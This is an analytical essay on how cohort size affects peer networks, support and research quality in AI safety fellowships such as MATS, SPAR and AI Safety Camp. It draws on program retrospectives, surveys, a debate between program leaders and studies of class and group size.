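The researchers wrote to all 73 people who had completed the program between 2011 and 2020. Seventeen answered the survey, and the researchers interviewed six of them, chosen at random. All 17 said that meeting other students and faculty had improved their experience, and 13 called the effect very positive. Thirteen also chose "very positive" for the relationship with their mentor, while three chose "somewhat positive" and one was neutral.

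Mentors don't score higher on these ratings, and the first question combines students with faculty, so it can't show how much the students alone contributed. Fakhoury and Peterson base their conclusion that the mentor mattered most mainly on comments from several alumni, who named working with a professor as the best part of the program. Many alumni were also still in touch with their professors but not with their fellow students. Some explained that people had moved away, that the pandemic had intervened, or that they had never been friends outside the program. Others had stayed in touch with their cohort. With so few replies, one or two more could change the results, and alumni who still meet a former professor may be especially likely to answer an email from the program.

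A student in a cohort of ten has only nine others to get to know, so network density could easily reach 100 percent. Fakhoury and Peterson suggest that mentors may have mattered more because students saw them every week and their peers only once a month. That fits the view that time limits relationships more than cohort size does. At MATS, where alumni were very positive about their peers, fellows work full time and many share an office, meals and housing. The two programs differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show that a cohort of 60 is better than one of ten, but it is a reason not to assume that a small cohort will form lasting ties on its own.

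The undergraduates also describe help that doesn't depend on shared expertise. They advised each other on how to talk to professors, encouraged each other before presentations, and were relieved to find that others had the same difficulties. A governance fellow and an interpretability fellow could help each other in the same ways. If a cohort's subjects become more varied as it grows, this support may decline less than technical feedback does.

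### Why these surveys can't show an effect of size

The two MATS cohorts that answered similar questions differed in size by only three people. If each fellow knew ten others, they would know 16.9 percent of their peers in a cohort of 60 and 16.1 percent in a cohort of 63. Even if growth harms collaboration as much as the most pessimistic theory predicts, a comparison of these two cohorts would show almost none of that harm.

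Several other things changed by much more, as the table shows.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 60 | 63 |
| Mentors | 15 | 20 |
| Length of research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Fully remote fellows | 10 | 5 |
| Share of projects or talks on mechanistic interpretability | about 20 percent | 37 percent |
| Workplace in Berkeley | An office next to an AI safety workspace | A former inn that also housed fellows |
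| Median gain in professional contacts | 4.5 | 5 |

Two extra weeks, more people on site, a shared home or chance could each explain a difference of half a contact. With a standard deviation of 6.2 and 60 answers per cohort, the difference between two cohorts' average gains has a margin of error of about 2.2 contacts. Even if everyone in a cohort of 98 replied, the margin for a comparison with the summer of 2023 would still be about 2.0, so a real fall from an average of five new contacts to four could easily go unnoticed.

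There was also no control group, so MATS does not know how many contacts similar people gained over the same weeks without the program. Some fellows would probably have met colleagues anyway. Half of the fellows in the summer of 2023 said that they might otherwise have done independent research, and some in the winter would have worked with a mentor elsewhere. MATS therefore probably caused a smaller gain in contacts than it measured, and the difference may vary between cohorts.

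The alumni survey covered four programs, and the earliest were probably smaller, judging by SERI's short list of mentors. But MATS reports the four groups' ratings of peers together, so they can't be compared by program size. A breakdown by program would have been a weak test, with few respondents from each and different lengths of time for memories to fade, though it would still have covered a wider range of sizes than 60 to 63.

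Searches turned up no results on the same questions for a cohort of about 100 or more. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives head counts for the cohort of 98 and describes its closing symposium, where ten teams gave spotlight talks and every fellow contributed to a poster session (MATS, 2025). In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had spread ten-minute talks over two days so that nobody would have to choose between two rooms. If all 98 fellows had each given a ten-minute talk, the talks would have taken more than 16 hours. Members of the larger cohort therefore probably heard less about the average colleague's research at the symposium, but they may have had longer conversations about the few posters they stopped to read.

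Average ratings might miss what matters most to MATS. In a comment on the summer 2023 retrospective, MATS said that the one to five most successful fellows might account for most of a cohort's impact, and that judging anyone's career takes another three to twelve months. If so, a larger cohort could do more good by bringing together one exceptional pair of founders, even if the typical fellow made fewer friends. A survey at the end of the ten weeks would show a smaller median gain in contacts and miss the benefit.

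An unchanged median would be hard to interpret too. Suppose a cohort of 120 also reported a gain of five potential collaborators, all of them other fellows. Each person would have as many potential collaborators as before, but they would make up 4 percent of the rest of the cohort instead of 8 percent. To learn whether fellows in different streams still shared news and trusted one another, MATS would need to ask fellows separately about people in their own stream, in other streams and outside the program.

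## How programs have organized large cohorts

As MATS has grown, it has added mentors faster than fellows. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, or 4.4 fellows per mentor. The ratio was 4.0 in summer 2023, 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in the plan for summer 2026. A fellow who would once have shared a mentor with three others might now be the mentor's only fellow and have no peers in their stream.

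MATS has tried many other ways to bring fellows together, including random discussion groups, short talks and dinners at neighboring offices. Most of the published detail comes from its retrospectives on two cohorts of about 60. These retrospectives show what staff tried and what fellows thought of it, but seldom what caused the result.

### Streams with one fellow in them

Dividing the number of fellows by the number of mentors underestimates how many streammates the average fellow has, because large streams contain more of the fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, ten of the 63 fellows worked under Neel Nanda. If the other 19 mentors divided the remaining 53 fellows as evenly as possible, the average fellow had about three streammates, compared with about two if all 20 mentors had streams of equal size.

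With 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the way a program groups its mentors matters much more. If every mentor ran a separate stream and took at least one fellow, at least 80 of the 120 fellows would have no streammates. If 30 of those mentors instead formed one joint stream with 40 fellows, those 40 would have 39 streammates each, but at least 60 of the other 80 fellows would still have none. The average number of streammates could be 13 even though half the cohort had none.

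For the summer of 2026, MATS combined many of its mentors into a "megastream", in which they shared one application process and often supervised projects together. MATS also planned to place fellows with whole research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and LawZero. The autumn list has a similar joint stream called the "Anthropic Stream". Its fellows spend about a week trying out projects, which probably also helps them get to know one another because it gives them a practical reason to ask what others have tried.

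These joint streams cover empirical research on language models, so they do little for fellows in smaller fields. Some mentors in those fields connect their fellows with other researchers instead. One autumn mentor, who models the value of measures against pandemics, expects the fellow to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group. A summer mentor working on the theory of intelligent agents offered a weekly two-hour group meeting that might include outside collaborators, in addition to an hour alone with each fellow.

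Colleagues like these can replace much of the technical help that streammates would give, and they usually know more, but fellows may find it harder to admit confusion to them. MATS staff found that fellows sometimes hid problems from their mentors because mentors help decide who continues to the extension phase. A fellow might be just as careful around a senior colleague who could later offer them a job, but another fellow has no such power over them.

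The number of fellows per mentor fell partly because of how MATS allocated places. In the winter of 2023–24, it could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so its executives asked how much each mentor would gain from one more. They reasoned that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. This is a sensible way to spread mentoring, but it doesn't account for what the eighth fellow would have contributed to the other seven, or for the new mentor's only fellow having no peers under the same mentor.

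Larger streams also take more of a mentor's time. Of the mentors MATS surveyed that winter, 95 percent said another fellow would take time from their own projects, and 20 percent said it would take time from the fellows they already had. MATS could still have chosen fewer mentors with more fellows each, since it accepted only 27 percent of the people who applied to mentor in the winter of 2026. But having fewer mentors would have made the research less varied, and MATS deliberately supports many lines of research in case some fail.

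A joint stream partly avoids the choice between having a variety of mentors and giving their fellows a common group. In the winter of 2023–24, a group of mentors at New York University ran separate projects with small teams, but held meetings for the whole stream and expected people to comment on other projects when useful. A program could offer the same arrangement to governance or biosecurity mentors who would otherwise have one fellow each.

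### Discussion groups and talks

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS ran weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy to give fellows in different streams a reason to meet. Over seven weeks, the groups covered questions such as how hard alignment is and which governance measures would reduce risk. Alumni and other people from the field led the sessions, which usually lasted 60 to 90 minutes. MATS expected fellows to attend unless they opted out.

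The median fellow attended four of the seven sessions. When MATS asked, 51 percent said they would have preferred fewer sessions and nearly 6 percent said "many fewer". One fellow said the reading and discussion together took about half a day, which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached. Some found the material too basic, and many wanted firmer leadership of the discussions.

But the groups also had a social benefit that ratings of their content would not measure. MATS had assigned people to them at random, and one fellow said this led to conversations with more of the cohort than they would otherwise have had. The same fellow was glad to talk to a few people who were quiet on subjects other than AI safety. Such people may find it easier to join a conversation about a shared topic than one at a party.

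If a program randomly assigns fellows to new groups of eight each week, a fellow who attends four sessions will meet about 24 of the other 62 people in a cohort of 63, or 38 percent. In a cohort of 120, the fellow will meet about as many people, 26, but they will make up only 22 percent of the other 119. If the program kept the same groups throughout, each fellow would meet only seven people but would know them better.

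MATS decided to hold more of the sessions early and to let fellows opt in. Early sessions suit both purposes because fellows have more time then and more to gain from meeting people. Making the sessions optional spares fellows who would get little from the discussions, but the people who sign up are likely to be those who already enjoy talking about strategy, so the groups will mix the cohort less. A program that mainly wants people to meet could keep the random groups and drop most of the reading.

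Requiring attendance might not have worked anyway. In the summer of 2023, MATS had used four sessions of the existing Alignment 201 course. About a quarter of fellows attended none and only about 15 percent attended all four, partly because some mentors told their fellows to treat it as a low priority. A cohort-wide activity competes with the mentor's project, and the mentor has more influence over the fellow's future than the person running the discussion.

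Short talks take much less time. MATS's weekly lightning talks lasted five minutes each in the summer of 2023, and in the spring of 2024 MATS started a similar Tuesday session for the extension fellows in London, where staff also spoke. At twelve talks an hour, a weekly one-hour session could hold 120 talks over ten weeks, just enough for every member of the largest cohort to speak once, with no time for questions. A larger cohort would need longer or parallel sessions, and people would probably choose the parallel session in their own field.

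The MATS closing symposium changed from two days of talks in the winter of 2023–24 to ten spotlight talks and a poster session in the summer of 2025. In the winter, staff scheduled only interpretability talks on the first day, which made the program easier to follow but also made it easy for someone in another field to miss half the event. In the summer of 2025, MATS chose the ten teams for the spotlight talks based on research plans that fellows had written halfway through the program. A team whose best idea came in the last month could still present a poster, but had little chance of addressing the whole cohort.

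MATS also relied on fellows to organize events. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows ran a session of quick one-to-one introductions, a career planning workshop and an interpretability event, and some invited guest speakers. They also arranged music nights and an origami social. Each of these needs only one willing organizer, so a larger cohort should have at least as many events, and may have too many. In the summer of 2023, MATS hosted 23 seminars by guests and concluded that attendance was too low to justify that many. It also sent so many announcements that, on at least one occasion, a sizable fraction of a cohort of only 60 didn't know about an imminent deadline.

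The next winter, MATS cut the guest seminars to 12. It also planned to encourage fellows to give full seminars, because the few they gave in the summer were rated well even compared with those by experienced researchers. Talks by fellows also help build a community, because the audience can find the speaker at lunch the next day.

### Community managers and visits to other offices

Some fellows need more help than events can provide, and at MATS they could turn to the community manager. In the summer of 2023, about 15 percent of fellows accounted for most of the manager's meetings, and about half met the manager just once. The following winter, 67 percent had one meeting and a small number came often.

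MATS asked fellows how many productive hours this support had given them, and the median answer was zero in both cohorts. The totals were 202 hours in the summer cohort and 170 in the winter cohort, each with about 60 fellows. These are fellows' own guesses, but they suggest that a few people gained a great deal. An average would hide that difference, and a program that judged by the median alone would eliminate the job of providing this support.

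If the summer pattern held in a cohort of 120, about 18 people would need most of the manager's time, compared with nine in a cohort of 60. A second manager could restore the amount of help per person, but it would be harder to replace a single manager who knows everybody. One fellow, who was mostly remote in the winter of 2023–24, learned from the community manager how other streams were doing. Two managers who each know half the cohort can pass on that kind of news only if they talk to each other regularly.

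The job also benefited fellows who hardly used the support. Several said they were glad to know someone was looking out for them, and one thought the support had helped indirectly by making other fellows feel better. MATS kept these conversations separate from the evaluation of fellows' research so people could ask for help without harming their prospects.

The community manager organized social events, including outings for fellows from underrepresented backgrounds, such as older fellows, religious fellows and women. These outings deliberately encourage fellows to group by background, which may otherwise worry a program, and they should be easier to fill in a larger cohort.

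MATS also took fellows to meet people outside the program, with mixed success. In the winter of 2023–24, the cohort had a lunch at FAR Labs and a dinner at Constellation, both offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. There were too many fellows for the number of hosts, which caused dissatisfaction with the lunch and, to some extent, the dinner. Fellows rated the dinner about one point higher than a similar one the previous summer. MATS attributed the improvement to holding the dinner at Constellation instead of at its own office, which brought in more of the hosts. Participants in two other programs based at Constellation may also have helped.

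This is one of the few problems that MATS staff themselves connected to the number of fellows. If 40 hosts come to a dinner with 60 fellows, a fellow who starts talking to a random guest has a 40 percent chance of meeting a host. With 120 fellows and the same 40 hosts, the chance falls to 25 percent. The number of hosts can't easily grow with the program, since hosts have their own work to do and other guests to entertain.

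A program can keep its fellows from outnumbering the other guests at a hosted party by sending 20 at a time, though the hosts must then give up more evenings. Each group could mix fellows from different streams, so that they would also meet one another. A large conference avoids the problem altogether. Fellows were a small minority of the attendees at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they rated it above every other networking event that winter.

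### Larger cohorts or more of them

A program that wants to train more people can admit larger cohorts or run them more often, and in 2026 MATS chose to do both. MATS said the move to three cohorts a year was "to expand capacity" and did not present it as a way to keep cohorts small. It still advertises a sense of community and promises "a close-knit cohort" in its invitation for winter 2027, but gives no size for that cohort.

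Suppose a program wants to train 240 people a year, and three quarters of them stay for a six-month extension. The table compares two cohorts of 120 with three cohorts of 80, using the earlier assumptions that each fellow gets to know ten others and that 2 percent of fellows share a rare interest.

| | Two cohorts of 120 | Three cohorts of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Other fellows in the same cohort | 119 | 79 |
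| Network density | 8 percent | 13 percent |
| Chance that someone shares a rare interest | 91 percent | 80 percent |
| New and extension fellows present at once, on average | 210 | 170 |

In three smaller cohorts, fellows can get to know each other somewhat more easily but are somewhat less likely to find a rare match. Both differences are modest, and they shrink further once extension fellows are included. About 90 extension fellows would be present at any time under either plan, because 180 a year would each stay for half a year. Dividing the intake while keeping everyone in the same offices will therefore reduce the number of people at lunch by only about a fifth.

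More frequent cohorts also have effects not shown in the table. Staff must welcome a new group three times a year and have less time between groups to fix what went wrong. In 2026, MATS had only about a month between its summer and autumn cohorts. Mentors who are available for only one season have more dates to choose from, but each season may then offer fewer subjects. If the rare interest is in one mentor's field, the people who share it will tend to come in the same season anyway, so the chance of a match may not fall.

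A third option is to drop the cohort. A residency run with the MATS team accepts up to 30 people a year through three application windows. Each resident has an individual plan, and start dates are rolling, so nobody has to wait for a cohort to begin. But someone who arrives alone meets people who have already made friends, while the members of a new cohort are all looking for friends in the same week. The plans for residents mention peer accountability, perhaps because it won't develop by itself.

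Startup accelerators faced similar choices earlier. Y Combinator, which invests in young companies and coaches them in batches, grew to about 84 companies in a batch in 2012 and then made the next one smaller. It later divided its batches into groups, and since 2025 it has run four batches a year. The comparison with fellowships is loose, because founders often arrive with a cofounder they already know and can talk to, while a fellow with no streammates has no such person. Still, the smaller batch shows that a program can reverse its growth. A director unsure about a cohort of 150 could try it once and go back to 100, provided the program has asked the questions needed to tell whether it went badly.

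### The dispute over growth and quality

Some critics worry that larger cohorts admit weaker fellows. In a 2024 online discussion of the value of each additional fellow, one commenter argued that the last person admitted must be worse than the typical one, so a larger cohort must have lower average quality. A MATS staff member replied that fellows aren't chosen from a single ranking, because mentors use different criteria and seldom compete for the same applicants. The staff member added that one more place often lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have turned away.

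That answer is persuasive for a cohort that grows by adding mentors, as MATS has. It is less persuasive for a program that gives the same mentors more fellows, since each mentor does have a queue of applicants. The staff member conceded that the argument was right if nothing else changed, but thought the effect was small. MATS staff had also often overestimated or underestimated fellows, even after reading their research plans. If they can't reliably tell who will do well, the last person admitted may not be much worse than the others.

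Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether good people prefer a large program. One suggested that some might come only if the intellectual scene was big enough, or because a larger cohort was more likely to include a useful collaborator in their exact area. The critic thought the quality of the scene mattered much more than its size, and expected a larger program to put off the best applicants. Neither had data, though a program could get some by asking people who decline its offers.

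Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, disputed the fear that growth dilutes the field in a late 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*. He noted that an influential memo had warned of this in 2022, and that the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about it. In the comments, he added that MATS's standard had risen with every program for four years.

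Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, whose team had shared its campus with MATS's cohort in the winter of 2023–24, strongly disagreed. He thought the quality of the median participant had kept falling, and had assumed that MATS knew this and considered it a worthwhile trade-off for bigger cohorts. He said that half the fellows at the end of a recent program couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence, and lost interest when he brought up strategy. He acknowledged that they might be better at machine learning.

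Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. He said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen. He thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and suggested Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical research. He said MATS had become better at finding people who advance existing approaches through experiments. The share of fellows inclined to connect new theory with practical research seemed to have fallen, but Kidd believed their number had generally risen as cohorts grew.

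Kidd and Habryka could both be right about this last point, since Kidd was counting what the program produces and Habryka was describing what it is like to talk to the people in it. If 30 percent of a cohort of 60 enjoy discussing strategy, that is 18 people. If 20 percent of a cohort of 120 do, that is 24. The larger cohort gives the field six more such people, but a fellow who starts a conversation at dinner there is less likely to be talking to one.

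The acceptance rate is weak evidence. Habryka pointed out that a program with more applicants has more people trying to look like good candidates, so he would expect the rate to fall if his theory were right. He also suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more of them were looking only for machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed with that description and saw it as an advantage.

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's records, has since provided some figures on the ratings. The analysis is hosted outside MATS's website and may be an internal draft, so the figures should be treated with some caution. Mentors rated fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table gives the average of the four ratings on a ten-point scale.

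| Cohort | Ratings | Mean | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22 percent |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33 percent |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25 percent |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40 percent |

The latest cohort has the highest mean rating and the one before it has the lowest, which fits neither the steady rise Kidd described nor the continuous fall Habryka described. The ratings also show no clear relation to cohort size. The analysis includes publication records for 87 people whose latest cohort was winter 2026, so that cohort probably had at least 87 fellows, and it was rated higher than both a similarly sized cohort in 2024 and a slightly larger one in 2025. All four cohorts were fairly large, so the ratings don't show how any of them would compare with the 31 fellows of 2022.

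The ratings also don't test Habryka's main complaint. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analysis, mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on all four qualities, as if they were recording one general impression. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments might therefore give a generous mark for knowledge of AI safety too. The coding test is weaker support than Kidd suggested. Its scores helped predict admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, perhaps partly because most admitted fellows had scored well.

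People with first-hand knowledge of the cohorts gave some support to both sides. One participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts thought Habryka's remark was "sadly somewhat true", and had met people in the later cohort who seemed never to have thought much about the danger. But the same person recalled that few fellows in either cohort were deeply concerned about it. If so, the culture Habryka misses had already disappeared when the cohort had 60 people, or had never been typical.

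A mentor at a recent poster session thought most projects looked shallow. The mentor attributed this to incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can quickly recognize. In response, the mentor had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking. Another commenter suspected that fellows avoided strategy discussions because they were competing for extension funding. Neither cause depends directly on cohort size, so a small cohort with the same rewards might behave the same way. Kidd said MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but they drew little interest compared with its seminars.

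### Remote programs built from small teams

SPAR, a part-time research program, accepted about 300 people in a round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. It grew this large by giving up most of what makes a cohort a community. Kidd explained that such growth is easier for a program that is remote, pays no stipends and lets people take part alongside other commitments. Participants join small project teams, where they can expect to find their peers.

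If 300 people form 75 teams of four and nobody meets anyone outside their own team, only 450 of the 44,850 possible pairs meet, a network density of 1 percent. By that measure, the program is a far weaker community than MATS. But each participant has three teammates whether the program has 150 members or 300, so they would hardly notice if it doubled in size. Growth can't damage contact between teams if there was hardly any to begin with, and it gives applicants a wider choice of projects.

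Team members depend on one another's work, so they have to read it, and they have a reason to point out mistakes that would affect them. A MATS fellow with an independent project may lack this kind of contact. But a team of four has little to fall back on if two members quit or don't get along. A fellow in a shared office who has a difficult streammate can still spend time with other fellows.

AI Safety Camp is another remote program organized around project teams. *Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study*, a post comparing programs like these, puts the camp's budget at $60,000 to $300,000 a year. It says the camp was the only program it covers that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. A low budget lets a program admit people whom a program with housing and stipends would consider too risky.

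Kidd said he would bet that the average SPAR participant had much less impact on research than the average MATS fellow. He may well be right, but we couldn't conclude from that whether small remote teams are a bad design. MATS is more selective, pays its fellows and has them work full time, so they would probably achieve more even if they never met. Kidd acknowledged that there might be many such differences and proposed following the participants of several programs over time. Someone defending AI Safety Camp suggested instead comparing its successive editions by the papers, grants and jobs that followed each. The design would stay roughly constant, so if the editions differed enough in size, this comparison would be better evidence of how growth affects a team-based program.

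MATS's megastream combines project teams like these with a shared office and a larger cohort. Fellows there can get help with their work from a few close colleagues and still meet people from other fields at lunch. Fellows who work alone on a project and don't share a mentor are probably most at risk in a large cohort, because they have neither the team that SPAR provides nor the streammates that MATS fellows once had.

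## Comparisons of large and small schools, classes and teams

MATS changed too much between cohorts for its own data to isolate the effect of cohort size. Researchers can compare people in large and small schools, university courses and laboratories during the same years. But the large ones still differ from the small ones in other ways, and few of these comparisons cover groups of 30 to 120 people, the range that matters most to a fellowship.

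### Friends on large and small campuses

Bahns, Pickett and Crandall (2012) compared students at the University of Kansas, which had more than 25,000 students, with those at four rural Kansas colleges of about 500 to 1,000 each. According to Live Science's *In Diverse Groups, We Choose Pals Like Us*, they approached pairs of students in cafeterias and student unions, 268 people in all. Both members of each pair answered questions about their attitudes, values and habits, such as drinking and exercise, and more than 85 percent of the pairs said they were friends. Pairs at the large university were more alike, but pairs at the small colleges felt closer, averaging 5.9 on a seven-point scale of closeness, compared with 5.2 at the large university.

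The psychologists found no difference between the campuses in how long friends had known each other or how much time they spent together, but students at the large university thought it would be easier to find new friends. Bahns believes this explains the gap in closeness, because people who can't easily replace a friend may put more effort into the friendship they have. If so, a fellow in a cohort of 120 could spend as many evenings with the same ten people as a fellow in a cohort of 30 and still end up less attached to them.

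But all the evidence about large campuses comes from one university. The small colleges also had more black students, as Time's *Friends Like Me* points out, so the campuses differed in composition as well as size. And because students choose where to study, someone who wants a tight community may pick a small college and then work harder at friendships there.

Siwei Cheng and Yu Xie (2013), in *Structural effect of size on interracial friendship*, tried to separate the effect of group size from that of racial mix. They simulated groups in which everyone prefers friends of their own race but also has other preferences, and chooses the friend who suits them best overall. As the groups grew, friendships between races became less likely, even with the same racial mix. The effect was stronger when people had more preferences and weaker when chance played a bigger part in friendships. Data on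 4,745 American high school students were consistent with the main result.

The University of Michigan's *The bigger the group, the smaller the chance of interracial friendship* (2013) explains why larger groups have this effect. In a small group, people are unlikely to find someone of their own race who also shares their hobbies, beliefs and sense of humor, so they have to compromise on something. In a large group, they can find friends who match on all of these.

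The same could happen with research fields. Suppose a fifth of a cohort are governance fellows, and one of them wants a friend in governance who also shares four of their tastes, each shared by half the cohort. In a cohort of 30, there are five other governance fellows, and the chance that at least one shares all four tastes is 28 percent. In a cohort of 120, there are 23 others, and the chance is 77 percent. The fellow in the smaller cohort is therefore more likely to compromise, perhaps by befriending someone in interpretability. If the fellow cared about only one taste besides the field, the chance would be 97 percent even in the smaller cohort, so a larger cohort would make little difference.

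This gives another reason why more choice might lead to more sorting, even if the mix of fields stays the same. But it relies on people finding the best match available, which fellows don't have time to do. They will make some friends just by sitting near them, so sorting should increase less than in the simulation. The high school data also have a weakness, since larger schools may divide students into more separate courses and clubs, which would keep groups apart even if students had no preferences.

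McFarland, Moody and colleagues also found more segregation and clustering and stronger social hierarchies in larger American schools, according to a summary from Add Health, a long-running survey of young people. They argue that students in these schools lose less by excluding someone because there are plenty of others to befriend. But the excluded student also has more alternatives. In a cohort of 30, a fellow who falls out with the main group of friends may have nobody else to eat with.

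### Whom to ask for help

Teammates need to know whom to ask for help, even if they aren't friends. Researchers had two standard explanations for why individuals perform worse in larger teams. People may make less effort if nobody will notice their contribution, and it is harder to fit members' work together in a large team. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, calls these motivation loss and coordination loss.

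Mueller (2012), a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a third explanation, which she called relational loss. Members of larger teams expect less help from their teammates when they struggle, which may harm their work. Roberto (2011) noted in a blog post on the study that she did not dispute the other two effects.

In Time's *The Unexpected Costs of Collaboration*, Mueller describes people in larger teams as lost: "They didn't know who to call for help". They didn't know the other members well enough, and doubted that anyone they asked would have the time or commitment to help. They also couldn't go to the team leader, because that would look like admitting failure. Some MATS fellows hid problems from their mentors for a similar reason. These fellows depend on peers for help, and Mueller's account suggests that such help may feel harder to find in a large stream.

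Relational loss concerns the help people think they can get, which may be less than their teammates would willingly give. A program could therefore reduce it with little effort, for instance by telling each fellow which two or three people have agreed to answer questions about code. This would not help a team whose members really are too busy to answer.

The link between support and performance may have other explanations. People who are doing badly probably need more help, so they have more chances to be disappointed by their colleagues. Organizations may also give their hardest tasks to large teams, whose members would then struggle for reasons unrelated to team size.

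Mueller also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which larger groups tended to outperform smaller ones, though each additional member added very little. So a stream of 40 could produce more research in total than a stream of four, even if each of its fellows felt less supported. But members of a work team depend on one another to finish a shared task, so Mueller's results are more relevant to project teams in the megastream than to the whole cohort.

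### Exam marks in classes of 10 to 150

In *Heterogeneous class size effects*, Bandiera, Larcinese and Rasul (2010) used records of graduate students at a British university from 1999 to 2004 to study how class size affects learning. They compared each student's marks in small courses with the same student's marks in large ones (described in their VoxEU summary). This avoids comparing students with classmates who are more able or more motivated.

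The published paper gives an effect size of −0.108 at the average class size of 56 students, although the more detailed estimates show no effect in the range that includes 56. Marks fell as small classes became medium-sized and again as large classes became very large. The table gives these losses as a share of the usual variation in one student's marks across courses. That variation is only about 7 percent of the average mark, so the last column converts the losses into points, assuming an average of 60 out of 100.

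| Change in class size | Loss, as a share of the student's usual variation | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 12.5 percent | 0.5 |
| 25 to 45 | 12.5 percent | 0.5 |
| 45 to 80 | None | 0 |
| 80 to 150 | 25 percent | 1 |

If the losses build up evenly within each range, growing a class from 30 students to 120 lowers a student's score by about 24 percent of that student's usual variation, or one point out of 100. More than half of that drop comes after the class passes 80. In a class that grew from 58 to 120, as MATS's cohorts were due to, scores would fall by about 14 percent of the usual variation, or a little over half a point. None of the theories about larger groups predicts a flat stretch between two drops.

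The economists suspect that students in the largest classes get less individual attention. They found no evidence that lecturers taught differently in large classes, or that departments assigned worse lecturers to them. A shortage of library books would have hurt poorer students most, but the effect of class size was no larger for them. The effect was about 50 percent larger for the top tenth of students than for the average student, and almost four times as large as for the bottom tenth. Good students should cope with a noisy lecture hall at least as well as anyone else, but they may gain the most from talking to a teacher.

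A large cohort may not harm fellows more than it harms ordinary students, even though fellows are highly selected. If the explanation is right, the harm comes from sharing a teacher, and MATS now has fewer fellows per mentor than it once did. The result applies better to services that one person provides for everybody, such as a community manager's support or a guest speaker's answers to questions after a seminar.

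Comparing the same students' results in small and large courses can still mislead, because students choose many of their courses, and a small one may attract the few people who love its subject and would do well in it at any size. *Class Size and Class Heterogeneity* (De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Woolston, 2010) avoided this problem by studying a university that assigned students to classes at random. There, 20 more students in a class lowered the average grade by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 20 fewer raised later wages by about 80 euros a month, or 6 percent.

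Random assignment makes it much more likely that class size itself caused the loss. But De Giorgi and colleagues found a stronger effect among students from lower-income families, while Bandiera and colleagues found no difference by wealth, so students in large classes may have lacked different things at the two universities. Neither study measured how much students learned from one another, which could have gone up or down while their marks fell.

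### Papers from research groups of up to 31 people

Research groups resemble streams more closely than lecture classes do, because a few people work under one senior researcher. For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments and got usable answers from 398 group heads, or 14 percent. The groups had between 1 and 31 members, including the head, and averaged 7.3. The researchers then looked up what each head had published over five years.

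The groups that Cook and colleagues studied published an average of 22 papers in five years. A group twice the size of another published only about one and a half times as many, but the figures don't clearly show that people in larger groups get in each other's way, because a straight line fitted them about as well as the curves that were tried. On that line, a head working alone publishes about ten papers in five years, and each additional member adds 1.9, whether the group is large or small.

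A group of six then publishes 3.3 papers per person and a group of 21 publishes 2.3, although the twentieth recruit adds as much as the first. The average falls because more people share the head's ten papers. A fellowship could make the same mistake if it judged growth by an average. Suppose a few exceptional researchers visit every cohort and start the same number of projects in each. Projects per fellow would fall as the cohort grew, even if fellows helped one another as much as before.

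Group size had little to do with the quality of the papers, at least by the rough measures available. It explained only 2 percent of the variation in journal impact factor, which reflects how often researchers cite a journal's papers, and was similarly weakly related to citations of the papers themselves. The kinds of researchers in the group mattered more for output, with each postdoctoral researcher adding about 3.5 papers over five years and each PhD student about 1.5.

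The main reason for doubt is that Cook and colleagues counted members on the day of the survey but papers from the years before it. Heads who publish a lot win grants and can hire more people, so some groups may have been large because they were productive. Heads of unproductive groups may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

Earlier studies disagree on how group size affects productivity. Cook and colleagues say that in most, papers per member either fell as groups grew or showed no relationship to group size, and that claims of an ideal size have little statistical support. Another review, *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, covers 13 papers on research teams. Three found that larger teams were proportionally more productive, three found that they were less so, and three found no difference. Two found that medium-sized teams did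 best, and two had mixed or unclear results. These results give a director no good reason to aim for a particular number of fellows per stream.

Cook and colleagues favor funding many small groups, though they warn that hiring more group heads would probably lower their average quality. MATS may face the same drawback as it adds mentors. But the British figures are little help in judging what a researcher loses by having few immediate colleagues. A biologist in a group of two can usually find other groups along the corridor, while a fellow with no streammates has a cohort nearby whose members may know much less about the fellow's subject.

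### What carries over to a three-month cohort

Only the study by Bandiera and colleagues clearly covers the full range from 30 to 120 people, and it measured exam marks. The largest British research group had 31 members, and the smallest Kansas colleges had about 500 students.

If closeness falls by the same amount each time a group doubles, we can roughly estimate the loss when a group grows from 30 to 120. The University of Kansas was 25 to 50 times as large as the small colleges, or about five doublings, and the gap in closeness between the campuses was 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Growth from 30 to 120 is two doublings, which would imply a loss of slightly under 0.3 points. But most of the loss may occur when a group first becomes too large for everyone to know everyone else. All the Kansas colleges were well past that size, so the fall between 30 and 120 could be much larger.

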